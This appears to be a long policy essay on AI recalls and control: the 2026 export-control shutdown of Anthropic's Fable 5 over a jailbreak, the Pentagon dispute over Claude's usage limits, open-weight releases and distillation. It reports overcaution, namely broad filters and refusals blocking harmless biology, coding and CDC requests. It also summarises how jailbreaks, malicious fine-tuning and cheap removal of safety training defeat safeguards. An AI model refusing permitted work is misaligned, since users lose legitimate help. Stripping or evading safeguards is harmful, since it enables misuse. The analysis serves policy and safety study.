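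That is a sensible reason to investigate quickly. It would also explain why officials treated Fable differently from GPT-5.5 even though both could produce the results in Amazon's report. But the case for the shutdown then depends on an inference from a small breach to a large one, which no public evidence supported. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

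Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says, however, that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the government has published no assessment describing one.

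### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Anthropic case as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

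The law is hard to apply to a served model. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the case for control is clearest for weights, since they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have blocked only the company's foreign employees from access, and some of those employees might have been needed to repair the fault. The government could perhaps also treat a dangerous answer, such as one that helps someone build a cyberweapon, as controlled technical information. That would justify a ban on every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was in dispute.

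The directive went further and covered any use of the models by a foreign national. Export law has not traditionally applied when foreigners use software that runs on American computers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to such remote use, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the regulations. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export only if the company "releases" it, and a user who receives an answer never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that the rules already exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. The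 letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country.

Legion LegalTech sued the government on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on whether the government had the power it used.

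### The repair and the return

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to offer it to a list of trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter granting permission, which also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Restoring Mythos 5 first made sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, since Anthropic could name every organisation on the list.

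Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after 18 full days offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

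The technical fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of attempts. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so its customers cannot work out how many jobs the classifier interrupts for each attempt it blocks.

It is also unclear whether the classifier prevented much harm. When it flags a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A person who repeated Amazon's technique in July would presumably have received a similar answer from the older model instead of Fable. The repair did make sense as a way to keep people from probing the limits of Fable's safeguards, which might lead to a more serious breach, and it gave the government a concrete change to point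 to.

It is also unclear how much of the 18 days the repair took. Stamos told Hendrix on 16 June that he believed Anthropic had already made small changes to the classifier, and he advised the government to call that a victory. Anthropic says it spent the two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials and other companies.

### A common measure of severity

On 12 June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one that uses four criteria, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

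| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak substantially speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works for a narrow task | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
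| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already widely available online |

The Amazon technique would score low for capability gain, based on Anthropic's evidence. The public accounts give too little detail to score it on the other three.

Capability gain depends on the date as well as on the model. IT Brief New Zealand describes an example from the draft involving Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped an attacker greatly, but finding it today adds nothing because ordinary scanners find it too. A developer could therefore relax a safeguard as other tools gain the same abilities, without any change in its own model.

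That is reasonable for judging whether a particular recall will help, but it creates a poor incentive if companies use it to decide how careful to be. The baseline includes the least guarded model on the market, so if one developer releases a capable model with weak filters, jailbreaks of everyone else's models count as less severe, even though the total danger has grown.

Anthropic promised to begin deploying countermeasures immediately for the worst class of jailbreaks, such as one attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It set up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. It also offered the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Researchers who find a jailbreak now have an established way to report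 it to Anthropic, but they are not required to do so before contacting the White House.

### Looser filters after the summer

Most of Anthropic's later changes reduced the number of harmless requests that Fable refused. The biggest complaint was about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that using a very broad block let the company release the model weeks or months earlier than waiting for a precise one would have. The company worried that a state or another well-equipped group might disguise weapons work as ordinary research. Legitimate research can be hard to tell apart from such work, since making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the germ it protects against.

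On 7 August Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the rules for which subjects to block, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests triggered the fallback about 85% less often. People could now ask Fable about their lab results or symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients.

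Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filters in the next version, Fable 5.1. According to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users may ask the model to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its programming tool, Claude Code, about 60% less often per session. The report that preceded the June shutdown had mostly shown Fable 5 finding vulnerabilities, and within months Anthropic was offering that ability to the public.

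This does not prove that the original block was a mistake. A crude filter was acceptable at launch because Anthropic could replace it later, and by the time of Fable 5.1 it had months of experience with real requests. Anthropic staged the release by subject, opening one at a time, whereas earlier staged releases went by model size or user group.

Anthropic also relaxed the retention rule in response to customer complaints. It designed a system in which large businesses keep the records in cloud storage they control and, by default, have their own staff carry out any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any retention. This gives them more privacy, but in the meantime Anthropic loses records it had said it needed. Eligible businesses are probably less likely than anonymous accounts to be attackers, but criminals steal API keys from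 such businesses, and a thief using one of those keys would also be exempt from retention.

### What a recall achieves when rivals have similar models

The case is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a served model within hours and later return it with a specific repair. How much harm the recall prevented is another matter. Earlier, e stood for the share of the continuing harm that a correction removes. Let s be the share of the blocked misuse that carries on with another model. The correction then reduces the total harm by only e × (1 − s). A full shutdown stops all misuse of the model itself, so e = 1. If nobody can find a substitute, s = 0 and the harm ends. If 95% of the misuse moves elsewhere, the shutdown removes 5% of it. (The 95% is invented.)

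The two sides were in effect arguing about s. Anthropic's tests suggest that s was close to 1 for the behaviour in Amazon's report, since attackers could get the same results from at least three companies' models. In June, s was probably much lower for the complete attacks that Mythos can build, so a recall could have prevented serious harm if Fable's filters had failed to block them. The government acted as though the filters had failed in this way, but the public evidence showed only the behaviour in Amazon's report.

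A brief pause was still defensible. Officials had an urgent warning from a company with deep knowledge of the model, and a pause could be reversed, unlike a successful attack on a hospital or a power company. But they could have tested Anthropic's main claim within days by giving the same prompts to GPT-5.5. The case for keeping Fable off until the end of June was weak unless the government had evidence it has not disclosed, such as proof of Chinese use.

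Anthropic could probably also have taken a narrower measure. It was already sending almost every biology question to Opus 4.8, and it could presumably have done the same with all cybersecurity questions while it examined the report. This would have been a restriction on features, in O'Brien and colleagues' terms, and would have disrupted customers much less than a shutdown because users with other work would have kept the model.

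The withdrawal also hurt defenders. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models could not do defensive security research. He wants more defenders to have the strongest models, because attackers can already use weaker ones to find flaws faster than people can fix them. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in access to such models. However, Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's reading support his technical point about the Amazon report.

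Stamos thought it lucky that Fable had been out for only about a week, too short a time for companies to build it into critical systems. He told Hendrix that if Opus 4.8, an older model, had been withdrawn that Friday, company systems would have failed around the world, because few customers have tested what happens when their software switches to another provider. A recall therefore causes the least disruption soon after release, when the developer also knows least about how people misuse the model.

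Stamos cited advice from Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, that companies should now keep an open-weight model in reserve. On the day of the interview, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.2, which Stamos described as only slightly behind Opus 4.8 on many coding tasks. Companies that followed the advice would cope better with the next shutdown. But if they moved their work to the downloaded model permanently, no government or developer could correct that model if it turned out to be dangerous. A recall that customers consider arbitrary can therefore reduce the number of users that later recalls reach.

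### A switch without written rules

The order made no exception for allies, and politicians in other countries drew a similar lesson about dependence. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI with electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Nolan reports that the shutdown strengthened calls for European countries to build or control their own models.

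Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, with protection against political favouritism. But the company argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

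Stamos compared the order with the US aviation regulator's grounding of a Boeing plane. In that case, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do before the plane can fly again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Stamos suggested that officials had either overreacted to something they did not fully understand or wanted to punish a company they disliked. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models, but Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the order. The public record does not show which explanation is right, though officials' motives would have mattered less if the process had used published criteria.

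Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn (2026) quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had said publicly in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general sale. But it would be bad if developers concluded that they should say less about their models' dangers, since officials and customers depend heavily on those disclosures.

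At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary testing scheme, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. In June, an unnamed person familiar with the events had described the arrangement to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime" under which companies would not dare to cross the White House.

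## Who sets the terms of use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In June 2026, the Commerce Department could get Fable 5 off the market because Anthropic was able to switch the model off. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had cited the same kind of power as a reason to ban Anthropic's products, fearing that the company might disable its model Claude or change Claude's behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could do neither because it did not control the systems on which the Pentagon ran Claude.

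### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work that it accessed through Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out this history. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its public one. The looser policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons choose and attack people without a human decision.

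The restrictions were in place for two years without trouble. In that time the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

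On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later observed that the threat to use the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, while the threatened designation implied the company endangered it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose the wider boycott.

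### A promise, a refusal and a switch

Three kinds of control could keep a customer from using Claude for a particular purpose. A contract can forbid the use, but this works only if the customer complies or somebody enforces the contract. Claude can also be trained to refuse, so it may decline a request even if the contract allows it. Finally, whoever has technical control of the deployed model can filter its answers, replace it or shut it down.

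In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but Judge Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

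The two limits the Pentagon objected to were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude. Claude Gov included software that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything.

| Kind of control | Claude on Anthropic's own service | Claude Gov in the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
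| Contract term | Anthropic can look for breaches and close accounts | Anthropic cannot see breaches or block them |
| Trained refusal | Anthropic can replace the model with a retrained version | A retrained version needs the Pentagon's approval |
| Power to alter or switch off | Anthropic has it | Anthropic does not have it |

Anthropic could ban the hackers of 2025 and withdraw Fable 5 because it controlled the service. When a government or a cloud company controls the system, the developer may lose those powers even though the users never receive the weights. If Claude Gov developed a fault, Anthropic would depend on the Pentagon to notice it, report it and install a replacement, so the Pentagon would largely determine the detection and correction times.

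### From a kill switch to the next version

Michael made the government's case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. On 17 March he repeated in a court declaration that the company might shut the model off. A second declaration a week later omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

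By then Anthropic had said that once Claude Gov is in place, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and that the model does not change on its own. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic said, it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it for use. The government offered no evidence against this account.

It relied instead on the fear that Anthropic might secretly build flaws, or its own moral judgements, into a future version. This is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon's tests can presumably miss faults, just as developers' own tests do. But the same is true for every company that supplies a frontier model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could have kept the one it had already tested while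 it looked for another supplier.

Other government actions fit poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, though replacing the software would have taken time. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Judge Lin that the designation in her case would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that separately. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract.

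The remaining issue was trust. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that this operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to it.

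Michael also said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander with minutes to act would have good reason to reject that arrangement. But it was a contract term that the Pentagon could turn down, and it gave Anthropic no means of stopping the software.

### Two courts and two definitions

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The first law, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and cleared the way for government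 employees and contractors to keep using Claude.

On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it should have given the company a chance to respond first. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

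The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under it. In April the court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of military technology during a war.

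On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this applies even if the person has no bad motive. Anthropic had told the court that it had no kill switch. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The majority added that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", in the same passage.

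That argument has some force. AI improves so quickly that a military stuck with last year's model would soon be at a disadvantage, which gives the company that trains the next version influence over its customer. But this influence takes months to have an effect, and a buyer can prepare by qualifying a second supplier, so it is a much smaller danger than a shutdown in battle. The majority's reading also seems to cover almost any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests.

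Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from neighbouring words such as "sabotage". On her reading, the law covers deceptive acts but not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions it has disclosed. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (reported in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November. Anthropic has won against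 the first designation, but the second still excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold "veto power" over it. That principle is easier to defend than the designation. Elected leaders, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters and courts for how the armed forces fight. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden missions, commanders might also have to check many contracts before acting.

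Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, where mistakes could have grave consequences. A developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, so his argument deserves considerable weight.

On surveillance, Anthropic also made the technical point that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it mainly argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be right, but it is also a political judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and expertise in training models gives Anthropic no special authority to make it.

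Still, declining to sell something is different from vetoing an operation. The easier it was for the Pentagon to replace Claude, the less power Anthropic had over military decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

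The same fact weakens the case that Anthropic's limits protected anyone. As with Fable 5's recall, their benefit depends on whether other models can do the same work. If another capable supplier accepts "all lawful uses", one company's refusal mostly keeps that company out of the work. The refusal may still have had some value as a public warning. In Judge Lin's view, the government had punished Anthropic for that public criticism.

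Many outsiders supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who later criticised the export order against Fable 5. Dean Ball also joined a brief for Anthropic, three months before he attacked the company's hidden limits on AI researchers. People can oppose the ban without wanting Anthropic to write the military's rules. Trade associations of government contractors, for instance, told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

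### Shevlane's replies to the concentration of power

The dispute is a hard case for structured access, which critics say concentrates power in the developer. A company that decides who may use a model, and for what, may decide badly or in its own commercial interest, and may not have to answer to anyone. Shevlane raised this objection himself and offered several replies.

One is his proposal that governments or independent bodies set public rules for access. Governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and they could similarly ban developers from supplying AI in ways that undermine the laws on its use.

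Another reply is that open access would not spread the kind of power critics care about. Shevlane borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a freedom to do something and a power over what others may do. Everyone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it, but no say over how a neighbour, an employer or a government uses it. Publishing a model can therefore widen its use while undermining collective decision-making, though people call both "democratization".

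Shevlane also doubts that the weak gain most from unrestricted technology. Making handcuffs widely available would mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee cannot simply decide to put the boss under AI surveillance.

Being able to download Claude would do little to protect Americans who fear mass surveillance. If Anthropic published the weights, the Pentagon could run them without agreeing to any contract. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would give it almost as much freedom. But Anthropic's usage policy doesn't give the public a say either, since voters did not choose the two limits and Anthropic could have dropped them as it dropped the others.

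The proposal for public rules is harder to apply in this case because the government that might write the rules was also the customer, and the Pentagon is a poor judge of what it should be allowed to do. Shevlane suggests that developers could deny AI to governments that want it for political repression, but that works only if those governments cannot dictate the terms of access.

The two roles should probably be separated. Congress could restrict mass surveillance with AI and require human decisions for certain weapons. Those limits would then apply under any supplier's contract for "all lawful uses", so the Pentagon could not avoid them by switching suppliers. Hegseth could no longer complain that technology executives were making the rules, and Anthropic would have less reason to complain that the law was out of date. Until Congress acts, a supplier's right to refuse a contract is a modest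 check on the government, provided that officials can buy elsewhere but cannot punish the supplier for refusing.

Such a law would also need someone who could detect violations. Anthropic could not, because it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. But Claude Gov already records risk scores, and Congress could give an independent inspector access to those scores and the conversations behind them.

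## Where control is lost for good: published weights and copied answers

When Anthropic supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon, it gave up technical control of the model but still knew who was using it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that knowledge too. A developer can also lose control of one of the model's abilities while keeping the weights secret, if competitors collect enough of the model's answers to train their own models. The developer can't take back the weights or the answers once others have them.

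### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often a model refused dangerous requests, but an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead used what they call malicious fine-tuning, in which they tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

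They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory instructions that another model had altered to include mistakes. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

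Their main comparison was with o3, a served OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" in both fields. In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity because gpt-oss had not refused those tasks before it. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow tools.

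According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI judged that publishing the weights would add little danger, and it released them.

At the time, OpenAI was already serving ChatGPT Agent, a model it treated as "High" in biology, because it could add safeguards and keep them in place. It held gpt-oss to a stricter standard, asking whether the model stayed below "High" after a skilled attacker had removed its safeguards. This is the right test for an irreversible release, since attackers will use the altered version.

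The answer may not stay true, however. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools simple, so a later attacker with better methods might get more capability from the same weights. OpenAI can repeat the test when such methods appear, but it can no longer withdraw the model if the result is bad.

### Expected harm when corrections fail

In the earlier expected-harm comparison, publishing the weights puts e, the share of continuing harm that a correction removes, close to zero. With the invented figures used there, final release led to 24 units of harm, and a served model with quick, strong correction led to 7.2. If the developer of a published model could still remove 5% of the continuing harm after three months, perhaps with help from the sites that host it, expected harm would fall only to about 23 units.

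Nearly all protection therefore has to come before release, which makes testing more valuable. A test that catches half of all dangerous models saves 12 units if the developer plans to publish the weights, but only 3.6 if it plans to serve the model and correct it well. A company that publishes one model and serves another should probably test the published one harder, even if the served one is somewhat more capable.

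Wallace and colleagues explain that the lack of useful interventions after release also led OpenAI to pay more attention to marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do with other models. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a long series, as it could have with the successive versions of GPT-2. If each new open-weight model raises the possible harm by 5%, the harm doubles after about 15 releases, even though each release adds little. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

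### Open-weight models in 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM 5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 later. Late in the year, the French company Mistral published Large 4 and Amazon published Ergo. Because these companies are based in different countries, no single government could stop the supply of published models.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Just Security, a law and policy site, gives a more recent estimate that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. That figure compares countries, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between open-weight and served models, though several leading Chinese developers publish their weights.

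The average lag may also be wrong for the ability that matters, because Epoch's wide range suggests that open models can catch up on one task more than a year before they catch up on another. Measuring the lag from a served model's release also leaves out any stronger models that developers keep for internal use.

A seven-month lag is too short for a relative standard to be safe. A model seven months behind the frontier in December 2026 would match served models from May, which would be about a year newer than o3. Its developer could truthfully call it well behind the frontier, yet it might be much more dangerous than anything OpenAI considered when it published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued at the same pace.

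### What a developer can do after publication

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what remains possible once the weights are public. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced it jointly with Z.ai, which has an interest in showing that companies can publish strong models responsibly. The framework nevertheless states plainly that little control is left.

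A developer can't see what someone does with a private copy of a model, but it can look for indirect signs of misuse. If criminals abuse a similar model served through an API in a new way, others are probably doing the same with downloaded copies. The developer can also examine altered versions that people post publicly, and companies can warn one another about incidents.

Developers can help investigators trace a model by building a watermark or fingerprint into its weights, which can identify a copy, even a modified one. They can also make the model leave a hidden pattern in its text or images. Tse and colleagues concede that people can defeat these techniques with some effort. A mark that survives identifies the model but usually not the person running it, so the developer still has no account to close.

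Tse and colleagues think the best remaining opportunity for control lies with the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, and the companies that build on them. A site can check who downloads a model and monitor what users upload, but the original restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. A site could also delete a dangerous model's files. This would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would remain on private machines and could reappear elsewhere. Licences are also a weak way to control use. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited military use.

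The developer may publish a repaired version, but users decide whether to install it. An honest company that learns of a security fault will probably switch, but an attacker who benefits from the fault will keep the old version.

Better protection has to be in the model from the start. Tse and colleagues count removing dangerous material from the training data among the most durable methods, because fine-tuning cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Partial removal may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved the biology data in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. Even thorough removal does not help if the user supplies the missing information or lets the model search for it.

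Safeguards that a developer adds after training are easier to undo. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated advanced methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a team that removed the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

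### The case for openness, and for degrees of it

The same loss of control has benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, which an API does not show, and can check the developer's claims without asking for permission. People can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can run it on their own machines during an attack. No government or supplier can switch it off, as Fable 5 was switched off for its users in June.

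Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, which indicates strong demand, but they found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models. Most of these benefits do not require the strongest model. For example, someone can learn how AI works with a small one.

Several proposals therefore tie openness to risk. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its dangers. Toh and Jain propose three tiers, which independent bodies would assign. Models for learning would have limited abilities and open weights. Models for research and business would face more registration and monitoring as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download them. A model would go into the highest tier indicated by its capability,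 autonomy, field of use or declared purpose, so a company could not escape the controls by calling a powerful model educational.

Tse and colleagues prefer to let a developer move towards publishing a model's weights in steps. In their example, Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely and through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, so the earlier steps help only if Z.ai would have stopped after a bad result.

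All these schemes depend on what other developers release. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. If nine developers keep their frontier models behind an API and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, anyone with the hardware can use those capabilities without registration or monitoring. A tiered system would need wide international agreement to work at the frontier, though it could still prevent careless releases in the countries that adopted it.

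### Copying a model through its answers

Developers routinely use distillation (training one model on another's answers) to make cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling a competitor's model can save them much of the cost of developing the same abilities independently.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

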